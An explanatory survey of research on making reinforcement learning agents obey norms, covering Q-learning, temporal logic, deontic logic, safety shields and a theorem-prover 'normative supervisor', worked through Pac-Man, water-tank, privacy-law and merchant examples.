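# Imposing deontic and temporal-logic norms on reinforcement learning agents

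## The basic concepts of learning agents, temporal logic and norms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number, such as points in a game or distance covered without a collision, that the designer assigns to outcomes. Anything left out of the reward doesn't affect what the agent learns, and designers usually leave out laws, manners and moral rules. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to include such rules by writing them in a formal logic and using the formulas to guide the agent's behaviour. They use temporal logic to describe the order of events and deontic logic to express obligations and permissions.

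*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) uses a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man as a test case. Pac-Man moves through a five-by-three grid with eleven food pellets, one ghost and one "power pellet". Each food pellet earns 10 points, clearing the board earns 500, and every move loses 1. Swallowing the power pellet makes the ghost "scared" for a while, and eating it then earns 200. The maximum score is 599 without eating the ghost and 799 with it. Neufeld's agent, trained on points alone, would often break a rule against eating ghosts, since it ate an average of 0.85 per game out of a possible one. In a larger maze with two ghosts and two power pellets, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler) reports that agents without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. The training had not failed in either case,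 since eating ghosts raises the score.

### States, rewards and Q-values

The standard model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, the actions available in each state, a probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. In the small Pac-Man game, a state records where Pac-Man and the ghost are, which pellets remain and whether the ghost is scared. The reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but makes it harder to handle rules that depend on the past, such as a duty to pay for something taken five minutes ago.

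A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare policies one has to add up rewards over time, and the usual sum gives later rewards less weight:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, 200 points that arrive three moves later are worth $0.9^3 \times 200 = 145.8$ now. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. Once the agent has the Q-values of the best policy, it can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

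In Q-learning the agent starts from arbitrary guesses at these values and corrects one guess after every move. If action $a$ in state $s$ earned reward $r$ and led to $s'$, the correction is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The learning rate $\alpha$, again between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

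Suppose Pac-Man stands just west of a scared ghost, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its current Q-values are 20 for moving east, onto the ghost, and 15 for moving west. It moves east and receives $200 - 1 = 199$ points, and the best action in the state it reaches has a Q-value of 10. This gives a new estimate of $199 + 0.9 \times 10 = 208$ for moving east, so the Q-value rises to $20 + 0.5 \times (208 - 20) = 114$. If the same thing happens again, the Q-value rises to 161, then to 184.5, and so on towards 208, because the calculation includes no rule about ghosts.

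The agent also has to try actions that look poor, or it would never find out that some of them are good. A common method is to pick a random action with some small probability and the best-looking one otherwise. Q-learning is "model-free", meaning that the agent doesn't need to know $P$ or $R$ in advance. But an agent that learns only from experience has to commit a forbidden act to find out its consequences.

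Rules about ghosts or red lights are stated in terms of propositions, which raw states do not contain. A labelling function therefore maps each state to the set of propositions true there, such as "scared" or "at market". Some definitions label only states, but Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, label state-action pairs, so that propositions can also describe actions. The labels need not be listed beforehand. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that a program can compute them as the agent enters a state, which helps when there are infinitely many states. The labels must be correct, because a car that fails to detect a red light can run it without its labels showing a violation. In the paper on the larger Pac-Man maze, Neufeld and colleagues concede that correct labelling would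 be a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and they suggest object detection from images as one way to meet it.

### Temporal formulas and automata

As the agent moves, its labels form a trace, a sequence with one set of propositions per step. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing such sequences. Computer scientists first proposed it for specifying concurrent programs, and they interpreted it over infinite runs. Games and car journeys end, however, and much of the work on norms therefore uses LTLf, the version for finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined in detail. It adds these operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies":

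| Operator | True at a given step when | Everyday reading |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ (next) | there is a next step, and φ is true at it | "On your next turn, stop." |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that | "She waited until the nurse came." |
| ◇φ (eventually) | φ is true now or at some later step | "He paid at some point." |
| □φ (always) | φ is true now and at every later step | "The door stayed shut to the end." |

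Some of these differ from casual English. "Until" requires that the second thing really does happen: if the nurse never comes, the formula is false, however patient the wait. "Next" is false at the last step of a trace whatever follows it, because there is no next step. And a few formulas change their meaning altogether when runs are finite. Over an infinite run, □◇φ means that φ keeps recurring for ever. Over a finite one, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, it shrinks to the claim that φ is true at the last step. The two operators do useful work together when an "implies" stands between them, as in

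$$\Box(\textit{take} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\textit{pay})$$

which is true when every step at which someone takes an item is also, or comes before, a step at which they pay.

A two-state automaton, a machine that reads the trace one step at a time, can check this formula. Its states are "clear" and "owing". It starts in "clear" and moves to "owing" when the labels include *take* but not *pay*. It returns to "clear" when the labels include *pay*, and otherwise stays where it is. A trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton ends in "clear", its accepting state.

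Suppose the five steps of a shopping trip have the labels { }, {take}, { }, {pay}, {take}. The automaton's states after these steps are clear, owing, owing, clear, owing. The formula is false of this trip because the automaton ends in "owing": the customer never paid for the last item. If the trip had ended one step earlier, the formula would have been true. The automaton also accepts a customer who takes two items and then pays once, because the formula requires only that some payment occur from then on each time an item is taken. A designer who wants one payment per item needs a different formula, and this kind of mistake is easy to make.

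Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton of this kind. According to *DeepDFA* (2026), a paper on using temporal logic in deep learning, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula in the worst case, but it is often quite small in practice. Its current state records facts about the past that the MDP does not. An agent needs one such fact, "owing", to learn to pay, so some methods combine the automaton's state with the agent's own in what they call an extended MDP.

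### Kinds of norm

Norms differ from temporal formulas, one reason being that a temporal formula describes what happens, while a norm concerns what ought to happen and people can and do break it. The basic notion of deontic logic is obligation, and O(α) means that α is obligatory. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, written F(α) = O(¬α), so F(eat ghost) is the duty not to eat ghosts. Most norms are conditional. O(α|β) means that α is obligatory when β is true, as in Neufeld's example O(lock|night), the duty to lock the door at night.

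Weak permission is the absence of a prohibition. If no norm in the agent's norm base (the set of norms that apply to it) prohibits turning left, Pac-Man may turn left. Strong permission is an explicit grant, typically an exception to a prohibition. For example, if eating ghosts is generally prohibited, P(eat blue ghost) allows the agent to eat the blue ghost but no other. An agent can leave either kind of permission unused but cannot violate it.

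Alcaraz describes two readings of a permission that makes an exception to an obligation. In the first, the obligation still stands, and an agent that uses the permission commits a violation in a less than ideal world. In the second, which he credits to the logicians Sergot and Prakken, the exception suspends the obligation, so there is no violation. A program that counts or penalizes violations must implement one of these readings.

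A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only when another obligation has been violated. In the standard example, the gentle murder, you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to do it gently. Neufeld distinguishes cases in which fulfilling the second obligation compensates for the violation from cases in which it only makes the violation less bad. If a payment fully compensates the owner of a private road, a driver may use the road as often as she likes so long as she pays. Gentleness does not compensate for murder, so the agent should obey the first norm whenever it can and turn to the second only when it has no choice. The difference matters for an agent that maximises reward, because it will accept any fixed penalty if violating the norm brings enough reward.

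Norms can also conflict. In a direct conflict, the same act is both obligatory and forbidden. For example, speeding is against the law, but a parent whose child is dying in the back seat ought to speed to the hospital. In an indirect conflict, two different acts are obligatory and the agent cannot do both, like someone who has to be at work and at their mother's birthday party at the same hour. The usual remedy is to give one norm priority over the other. Sometimes every available action breaks some norm, which Neufeld calls normative deadlock, and the agent then needs a way to choose the least bad violation. A simple way is to count the norms each action would break and choose the action that breaks the fewest, but this treats trivial and serious norms alike unless the norms are weighted.

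The norms discussed so far are regulative, meaning that they direct behaviour. Constitutive norms define what things count as, in the form "in context C, A counts as B". In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager of the shop. A ban on stealing cannot be applied without this definition, because a camera or a labelling function detects only a person, an item and a door. Neufeld makes the same point with a hospital file. If a norm forbids violating patient privacy and somebody opens file X, a breach follows only with a third premise, that opening file X counts as violating patient privacy. Constitutive norms are needed even in Pac-Man, where the available moves are directions such as "south", and moving south counts as eating a ghost only when a scared ghost is in the cell below.

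Finally, norms differ in when they must be met. A punctual obligation applies at each step where its condition is true. For example, a cyclist must wear a helmet whenever they are riding. A maintenance obligation, once triggered, applies at every step until a deadline. For example, after take-off, a passenger must keep their seat belt fastened until the sign goes out. An achievement obligation requires the agent to bring something about at least once before a deadline. For example, someone who borrows a book must return it before the end of the month. Neufeld's 2023 thesis uses "maintenance obligation" for what Neufeld and colleagues later call a punctual obligation.

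A punctual norm is the easiest to enforce, because the present state and action are enough to detect a breach. With an achievement obligation, no single step before the deadline is a violation. The borrower who keeps the book for one more day does nothing wrong until the last day, so a program that examines one move at a time will detect no violation until it is too late to prevent it.

### Where a norm can act on the agent

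Given the norms and the labels, a designer can intervene in the agent's available actions, in its reward or in its finished policy.

To impose norms on the agent's actions, a program checks each action against the norm base before the agent chooses, and removes those that would break a norm. In the worked example, this removes Pac-Man's move east, worth 208 points in the long run, so Pac-Man moves west, worth 15. The method works even on an agent that has learned nothing about norms. But if the program looks only one move ahead, the agent may obey every norm and still reach a position where every remaining move is a violation.

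To impose the norm through the reward, the designer subtracts a penalty $p$ whenever the agent breaks it. The learned value of moving east is then $208 - p$. With a penalty of 150, this value is 58, which is still higher than 15, so the agent eats the ghost. Only a penalty above 193 prevents this. This approach lets the agent plan ahead, since a penalty several moves away feeds back through the Q-values and the agent can learn to avoid the whole situation. But the penalty needed to make the agent obey depends on all the other rewards it could get.

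After training, a program can search the finished policy for states in which the agent's choices lead to violations, and change as few of those choices as possible. The agent keeps most of what it has learned and doesn't have to be retrained from scratch. However, the program must be able to predict where a changed choice would lead. Neufeld and colleagues point out that existing methods of this sort need an abstract model of the environment, which Q-learning does not require.

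## Why a temporal-logic constraint is not the same as a norm

Safe reinforcement learning research offers an alternative to filters that look only one move ahead, which is to compute in advance the states from which the agent can still avoid a violation and keep it within them. Because this calculation takes the rule as a temporal formula, laws and moral rules can sometimes be written as formulas too and handled with the same tools. This works for some norms but fails for others, because a norm stays in force after someone breaks it, whereas a broken constraint is just false.

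### How a shield works

A shield is a component that blocks actions which could break a temporal-logic safety constraint. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open. The agent must learn when to open the valve to keep the heater's energy use low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

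These rules form a safety specification, which means that every violation, such as an overflow, happens at a definite step and nothing later can undo it. A duty to pay with no deadline is not a safety specification, because it is never too late to pay, but adding a deadline makes it one.

The construction needs two automata. The safety automaton reads the water level and the valve setting every second and enters an error state when they break a rule, so its states have to record how recently the valve changed. The second, the abstraction, is a coarse model of the environment that lists the possible changes in the water level without their probabilities. It must include every change that occurs in the real tank, and it may include some that never do.

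A program combines the two into a game with 602 states, in which the environment picks the next water level and the system picks the valve setting. The program discards every state in which a rule is already broken. It then discards every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system without a safe reply, and repeats this until nothing more drops out. The states that remain are the winning region $W$. If the game is in state $g$ and the shield observes the label $l$, the allowed actions are

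$$\{\,a \mid \delta(g,l,a) \in W\,\}$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state of the game.

For the tank, the resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in while none flows out. Opening it at 93 litres could therefore raise the level to 99, which is still safe, but opening it at 94 could raise the level to the unsafe 100. A filter that checked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 97 litres, and a second later neither keeping it open nor closing it would be safe.

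If the abstraction is correct and the game starts inside $W$, the shielded agent always has at least one allowed action and never breaks the specification, during or after training, however little it has learned. The shield also interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then produce a violation whatever the agent did next.

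A shield can act before the agent chooses, by limiting it to a list of allowed actions. This technique is also called action masking, and learned ship controllers use it too. A shield can also act after the agent chooses, by replacing only the unsafe actions. An agent corrected this way may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. In tests on grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and in most cases learned faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

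All this depends on staying inside $W$. Suppose somebody opens the valve by hand at 97 litres, and a second later the tank holds 99. Closing the valve would break the three-second rule, and leaving it open for two more seconds could add 4 litres. Neither action leads back into $W$, so the set of allowed actions is empty. An engineer would close the valve at once, because wearing the valve does less damage than a flood. But the specification joins its rules with "and", so a little wear makes it just as false as a flood does, and it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

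If the starting state lies outside $W$, no shield can give the guarantee. When the tank does something that an incorrect abstraction rules out, the game counts as won from then on, and the shield allows every action.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, call this style of enforcement regimentation, because it makes violations impossible. They contrast it with sanctions, which leave an agent free to break a norm but penalize it afterwards. Human laws rely heavily on sanctions, and they also specify what must happen after a breach. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds such contrary-to-duty obligations in the Act, for example in Article 20, which concerns high-risk systems that fail to meet the Act's requirements. A shield has no such provisions, and an agent needs them if the shield's guarantee fails.

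### A privacy law in temporal logic

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, asks whether LTL can represent norms that people may break and then make good. His example is a fictional privacy act, which he based on Australian law. It has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information, except under a court order.
2. A collector who destroys illegally obtained personal information without having looked at it has a defence.
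3. Nobody may collect medical information, except those who are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information on the same day. It then notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread, which excuses the first offence. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it was also banned from collecting medical information, and it broke that ban. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors. All agreed that the medical collection was illegal, though he calls this only a "pseudo empirical validation".

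Let $A$ stand for collecting personal information, $B$ for destroying it, $C$ for a court order and $D$ for collecting medical information. The obvious translation of a ban on $A$ is $\Box\neg A$, "always not $A$". If permission is the absence of that ban, it becomes $\neg\Box\neg A$, which in LTL is equivalent to $\Diamond A$, "eventually $A$".

The defence in section 2 creates a problem for duties that apply when a ban is breached. A duty to destroy the information if the ban is in force and $A$ happens would have the condition $\Box\neg A \wedge A$. A ban can still be in force when it is breached, but this condition can never be true because "always" includes the present step, so no run could trigger the duty. Neufeld reports a related objection to translating "$p$ is obligatory" as $\Box p$: since everything follows from a contradiction, an agent that had violated one obligation could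 conclude that it may do whatever it wants.

Governatori therefore adds an operator for repair, $\otimes$. The formula $\varphi \otimes \psi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true at every step, or if $\varphi$ is false at some step and $\psi$ is true then or later. The act becomes four formulas:

- N1: $\neg C \rightarrow (\neg A \otimes B)$. Without a court order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it.
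- N2: $C \rightarrow \Diamond A$. With a court order, collecting personal information is permitted.
- N3: $\Box\neg A \rightarrow \Box\neg D$. If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information.
- N4: $\Diamond A \rightarrow \Diamond D$. If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information.

In the company's run, $A$ and $D$ are true at step 1, $B$ is true at step 2, and $C$ is never true. N1 is true because the destruction at step 2 repairs the collection at step 1. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because $A$ happens, which makes $\Box\neg A$ false, and an implication with a false condition is true. N4 is true because $A$ and $D$ both happen. So the unlawful run satisfies all four formulas.

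Lawful conduct can violate the same formulas. If the company collects personal information, destroys it and never touches medical records, the act excuses the collection, yet N4 is false because $A$ happens and $D$ does not. N2 is false if a company obtains a court order and never uses it. In both cases the formula turns a permission into an obligation.

The paradox comes mostly from reading "permitted" as "eventually". The illegal collection makes $\Diamond A$ true, and N3 and N4 use $\Diamond A$ to represent permission to collect, so the company gains permission by breaking the ban. Repairing the violation also contributes, because it keeps the run among the acceptable ones. Governatori argues that a repaired violation leaves the world in a state that still counts as legal, though less than ideal. If an act is permitted whenever it occurs in at least one legal state, the violation was permitted.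 He adds that the paradox is easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic, and he conjectures that it also arises in other logics with this account of permission.

### Describing the lawful runs instead

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* became a common citation against using temporal logic for norms in general. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that it refutes only one translation, and a poor one. They don't look for formulas that mean "forbidden" or "permitted". They write formulas that are true of the runs in which nobody breaks the act, of those in which somebody breaks it and repairs the breach, and of those in which a violation remains:

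- Fully compliant: $\Box(C \vee (\neg A \wedge \neg D))$
- Weakly compliant: $\Diamond(\neg C \wedge A) \wedge \Box((\neg C \wedge A) \rightarrow \Diamond B) \wedge \Box(\neg C \rightarrow \neg D)$
- Violating: $\Diamond(\neg C \wedge (D \vee (A \wedge \neg\Diamond B)))$

Every run satisfies exactly one of these. The company's run is violating, because at step 1 it collects medical information without a court order. Five simple cases show how the two translations differ:

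| What the company does | Under the act | Governatori's formulas | Class according to Alechina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No court order; collects both kinds of information, then destroys the personal information | Unlawful | All true | Violating |
| No court order; collects only personal information, then destroys it | Excused | N4 false | Weakly compliant |
| No court order; collects only personal information and keeps it | Unlawful | N1 and N4 false | Violating |
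| Court order; collects nothing | Lawful | N2 false | Fully compliant |
| No court order; collects nothing | Lawful | All true | Fully compliant |

The classification is still rough in places. Alechina and colleagues point out that $B$ should express that nobody reads the data until someone destroys it, and that a real law would set a time limit. The limit also matters for enforcement. Without one, as long as the company can still destroy the data later, no finite part of the run proves that it will not, so a safety shield has nothing to block.

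Governatori anticipated this kind of reply and called it useless, for two reasons. The first is that if someone derives the formulas from a system's lawful runs, the system is bound to satisfy them, so we learn nothing by checking it. This doesn't apply to a learning agent, whose designer writes the formulas before the agent has produced any runs. The second is that people have to work out which norms apply, and when, before they can write the formulas. This reason is harder to dismiss.

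In the privacy example, section 3 refers to permission to collect personal information, but the formulas mention only $C$, because someone has already worked out that a court order is the only source of that permission. Suppose parliament amends section 1 so that the consent of the person concerned is also enough. The exception in section 3 then widens without any change to its wording, but someone has to find and replace each $C$ in the temporal formulas that depended on section 1.

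### Exceptions, conflicts and a merchant with too much wood

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the two sides mean different things by "representing" a norm. An explicit representation would be an LTL operator that behaves like obligation. An implicit one is a compliance specification, a formula that is true of a run exactly when the run doesn't violate the norm.

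They prove that the explicit kind is impossible. Suppose the formula $O(p,q)$ meant "$p$ is obligatory when $q$" and were true of exactly the runs that comply with this obligation. Its negation, $\neg O(p,q)$, would mean that $p$ is not obligatory when $q$, which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, and $\neg O(p,q)$ must be true of every run. For a run that complies with the obligation, $O(p,q)$ and $\neg O(p,q)$ would then both be true, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that the negated formula, like the original, must be true of exactly the runs that comply with it. Someone could reject that assumption, but they would then have an operator whose negation no longer behaves as a permission should.

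A single obligation is easy to represent implicitly. "$p$ is obligatory when $q$" becomes $\Box(q \rightarrow p)$. Exceptions and conflicts take more work because LTL has no mechanism for letting one rule override another, so the designer has to write each exception into the rule it limits. If $p$ is generally obligatory but a strong permission allows $\neg p$ when $q$ is true, the formula is $\Box(\neg q \rightarrow p)$. The designer can resolve a conflict similarly once one norm has priority. For the parent driving a dying child to the hospital, the ban on speeding becomes $\Box(\neg\textit{emergency} \rightarrow \neg\textit{speed})$, and the obligation to speed in an emergency becomes $\Box(\textit{emergency} \rightarrow \textit{speed})$.

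Doing this by hand for a whole traffic code would be slow and error-prone, so Neufeld and colleagues automate it. Their algorithm checks whether each combination of labels violates the norms, using a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules can defeat weaker ones. It then writes a formula that bars the combinations that do. In Neufeld's example, there is a duty to save electricity when a room is empty, and having the lights off counts as saving it. The two labels, *on* and *empty*, give four combinations. Only the combination with both labels is a violation, so the formula is $\Box\neg(\textit{on} \wedge \textit{empty})$. The number of combinations doubles with each new label, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

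This partly answers Governatori's complaint, since nobody has to work out by hand which norms apply. However, a deontic logic now determines which norms apply, and the LTL formula only records the result.

Neufeld and colleagues try the method on a game in which a merchant crosses a forest to reach a market, collecting wood and ore on the way. Extracting and picking up resources earns rewards, as does delivering them. The merchant must be environmentally friendly, and picking up wood counts as deforestation, but a strong permission allows it to pick up wood if it is carrying none. The game labels only states, so the algorithm has to describe an action by the change it causes. "Picking up" becomes a step from a cell with wood to the same cell marked as collected, and the synthesized formula is equivalent to

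$$\Box((\textit{at wood} \wedge \textit{has wood}) \rightarrow \neg\bigcirc\textit{collected})$$

On the best path under this formula, the merchant brings exactly one piece of wood to market. The merchant still cuts wood from other trees and leaves it there, because cutting alone earns a small reward and no norm forbids it yet.

In a stricter version, cutting down a tree also counts as deforestation, and anyone permitted to pick up wood is permitted to cut it. The algorithm correctly handles this dependence of one permission on another, which also occurs in section 3 of the privacy act. But the formula represents cutting as a step from a cell with a tree to a cell with wood. If a merchant who already carries wood stands by a tree, and a loose log lies in the next cell, walking to the log changes the labels in the same way, so the formula forbids the walk even though it harms no tree.

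These tests are limited because no agent trained or ran with these shields. The shielding tool that Neufeld and colleagues planned to use was still under development, so they chose the best compliant paths by hand.

### When the danger is unavoidable

The hardest case for the method is a contrary-to-duty obligation. In another version of the game, the merchant is a pacifist and must stay out of dangerous areas, where bandits attack. If it enters one, it must negotiate, which means handing over its goods. The map has one dangerous area that the merchant must cross to reach the market, and another that it can avoid by giving up a more rewarding path.

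The algorithm produces four formulas from these norms. One requires that the merchant never be in danger, and the other three require that it never be in danger with wood, with ore, and with both, respectively. The first formula already implies the other three, and none of the four includes the original duty to negotiate. A merchant that obeys the formulas can never leave its home area, because every way out leads through danger.

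The reason is a simple entailment. Let $d$ mean that the merchant is in danger, $a$ that bandits are attacking it, and $u$ that it unloads its goods. The ban is $\Box\neg d$. The duty to unload under attack is $\Box\neg(d \wedge a \wedge \neg u)$. The first formula entails the second:

1. If $\Box\neg d$ is true of a run, then $d$ is false at every step.
2. Wherever $d$ is false, $d \wedge a \wedge \neg u$ is false too, so $\Box\neg(d \wedge a \wedge \neg u)$ is true of the run.

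Joining the two formulas with "and" therefore gives the same constraint as the ban alone. Once the merchant has entered the dangerous area, that constraint is violated whether the merchant unloads its goods or fights the bandits, so an agent that seeks only to satisfy it has no reason to prefer either action. The same problem arises for the shield that must choose between a worn valve and a flood.

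The alternative is to require only weak compliance, in which a run may violate the first duty as long as it fulfils the second. Neufeld and colleagues prove that, with some exceptions for norms that interact, the first duty then has no effect. When they remove the ban on danger and rerun the algorithm, the best path leads through both dangerous areas, including the one the merchant could have avoided. Weak compliance may be acceptable under the privacy act, because destroying the data legally remedies the breach. It would be absurd for the gentle murder, because the second duty compensates for nothing.

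The norms require the merchant to stay out of danger if it can and to hand over its goods if it can't. Whether it could have stayed out depends on the other paths that were open to it, and an LTL formula describes only the path it took. Alechina and colleagues note that a more expressive temporal logic, CTL\*, can state that a choice between different futures exists. But to choose a path, an agent needs an order among its possible runs so that it knows which is better, and it doesn't strictly need to state that the choice exists.

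The reply to Governatori succeeds on his own example, since LTL can correctly classify the runs under the privacy act. But LTL still can't express permission in its own right. It can represent a permission only as a case that some prohibition doesn't cover, and a person or another logic has to identify those cases. LTL can also describe fully compliant, weakly compliant and violating runs, but it doesn't rank them. The preference for full over weak compliance has to come from outside the formulas. So does any preference between one violation and a hundred, as Neufeld observes of normative deadlock. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) later supplies the missing preference through the agent's reward, with separate penalties for violating separate norms.

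## A theorem prover that filters the moves of a Pac-Man agent

In the merchant game, a theorem prover checked the norms only once, before training. In an earlier project, *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) ran the prover during play. Their program, the normative supervisor, checks a trained agent's possible moves at every step and removes those that would break a norm. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) repeated the tests on a larger scale and added permissions and a contrary-to-duty obligation.

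### The game and the vegan rule

The maze measures 20 by 11 cells and holds 97 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. Points are the same as in the five-by-three game, and colliding with a ghost that isn't scared ends the game and deducts 500 points. Pac-Man can eat each ghost once per power pellet, so ghosts are worth up to 800 points a game. The food and the win are worth 1,470, and clearing the maze takes more than 100 moves, each of which deducts a point, so no agent can score above 2,170, or above 1,370 without eating ghosts.

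The ban on eating ghosts comes from *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018). Without being given the rule, the agent inferred a reward function from 100 demonstration games in which the player avoided eating ghosts, and learned a ghost-avoiding policy from that reward. A second learning program chose at each step between this policy and one that only maximised points, and learned to use the ghost-avoiding policy whenever a ghost was scared.

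Noothigattu and colleagues used another program as the demonstrator. They trained it with a 1,000-point penalty for eating ghosts, then made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. The rule against eating ghosts has little moral content. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) supposes that Pac-Man's behaviour is ethical insofar as it eats no ghosts. The rule is a useful test because Pac-Man earns points by breaking it.

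Neufeld and colleagues call the game with this rule "vegan Pac-Man". They write the rule down because, they argue, an agent like Noothigattu's does not justify its choices, and it is unclear how the method would stay transparent with a more complicated set of norms.

### Rules that can defeat other rules

Defeasible deontic logic works with facts and if-then rules, and a rule's conclusion can fail when another rule opposes it. It has three kinds of rule:

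- A strict rule, $a \rightarrow c$, has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule, $a \Rightarrow c$, establishes $c$ unless there is evidence to the contrary.
- A defeater, $a \leadsto c$, cannot establish $c$, but it can stop a defeasible rule from establishing $\neg c$.

A subscript $O$ marks a regulative rule, so $a \Rightarrow_O c$ means that $c$ is normally obligatory when $a$ is true. A subscript $C$ marks a constitutive rule, whose conclusion is a plain fact. A superiority relation, written $>$, lists which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

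Neufeld and colleagues give an abstract example with three rules. To make it concrete, let $a$ mean that someone is in a library, $b$ that there is a fire, and $c$ that the person shouts.

The first rule, $r_0: a \Rightarrow_O \neg c$, forbids shouting in the library. Outside the library the rule doesn't apply, so shouting is weakly permitted. The defeater $r_1: b \leadsto_O c$ blocks the prohibition when there is a fire, so shouting in the library becomes strongly permitted but not obligatory. If $r_0$ were strict, the defeater would have no effect and shouting would stay forbidden. To make shouting obligatory during a fire, the designer instead adds the defeasible rule $r_2: b \Rightarrow_O c$ and declares that $r_2 > r_0$.

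A proof in this logic resembles an argument in three phases. Suppose there is a fire in the library and the prover must prove that shouting is obligatory. It first looks for a rule with that conclusion whose conditions are true, and finds $r_2$. Next it collects every rule for the opposite conclusion, here only $r_0$. It then has to rebut each of these by showing that the rule's conditions are false or that a stronger applicable rule defeats it. The person is in the library, so the conditions of $r_0$ are true, but $r_2$ is stronger and the proof succeeds. Without the statement $r_2 > r_0$, each rule would block the other, and the prover could establish neither the duty to shout nor the duty to keep quiet.

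In LTL, the designer would have to rewrite the ban on shouting to include an exception for fire. Here, the designer leaves $r_0$ unchanged and adds the exception as another rule. The logic is also computationally efficient, since proof time grows only linearly with the size of the theory.

### One move, from the maze to the policy

Suppose Pac-Man is in cell (2,3) and a scared ghost is in cell (2,5), two cells to the north. The agent passes the supervisor the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the possible moves, which can include North, South, East, West and Stop. The supervisor turns the state into the facts $\textit{pacman}_{2,3}$, $\textit{ghost}_{2,5}$ and $\textit{scared}$.

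The norm base contains one regulative rule, $\Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{eat}$, which has no conditions and so always applies. The supervisor adds the constitutive norms that connect "eat" to the agent's moves, and it writes these afresh for the cell that Pac-Man is in. The first one defines when a ghost is in range:

$$\textit{pacman}_{2,3},\ \textit{ghost}_{2,5} \rightarrow_C \textit{inNorthRange}$$

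The ghost is in range because it could step into cell (2,4) at the same moment as Pac-Man. In that situation, moving north counts as eating a ghost. The supervisor needs only one consequence of this norm, that a ban on eating is also a ban on moving north:

$$\textit{scared},\ \textit{inNorthRange},\ O(\neg\textit{eat}) \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{North}$$

The prover, a program called SPINdle, derives from these rules that North is forbidden. The supervisor deletes North from the list and returns the rest, and the agent's policy picks the remaining move with the highest Q-value. If South already had the highest Q-value, deleting North doesn't change the agent's move.

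The filter is deliberately cautious. The supervisor treats any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as a violation, even though the ghost might turn away, making a move north harmless. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the procedure returns either an empty list or a list of moves that break no norm. The proof holds only relative to the supervisor's rules and facts, so if a constitutive norm is missing, the agent can do something forbidden without the prover deriving a violation.

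### Choosing the lesser evil

When the list is empty, the supervisor has to select a violation. It takes each possible move in turn, adds the obligation to make that move as a fact, and runs the prover again. SPINdle's log shows which rules applied and which ones this new fact defeated, and the supervisor computes

$$\text{score} = \text{rules applied} - \text{rules defeated}$$

Rules whose conditions are false don't count. The policy then chooses among the moves with the highest score. The idea comes from the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy. Kumārila, a seventh-century author, discussed how to resolve conflicts among the commands of the Vedas and considered the principle of preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

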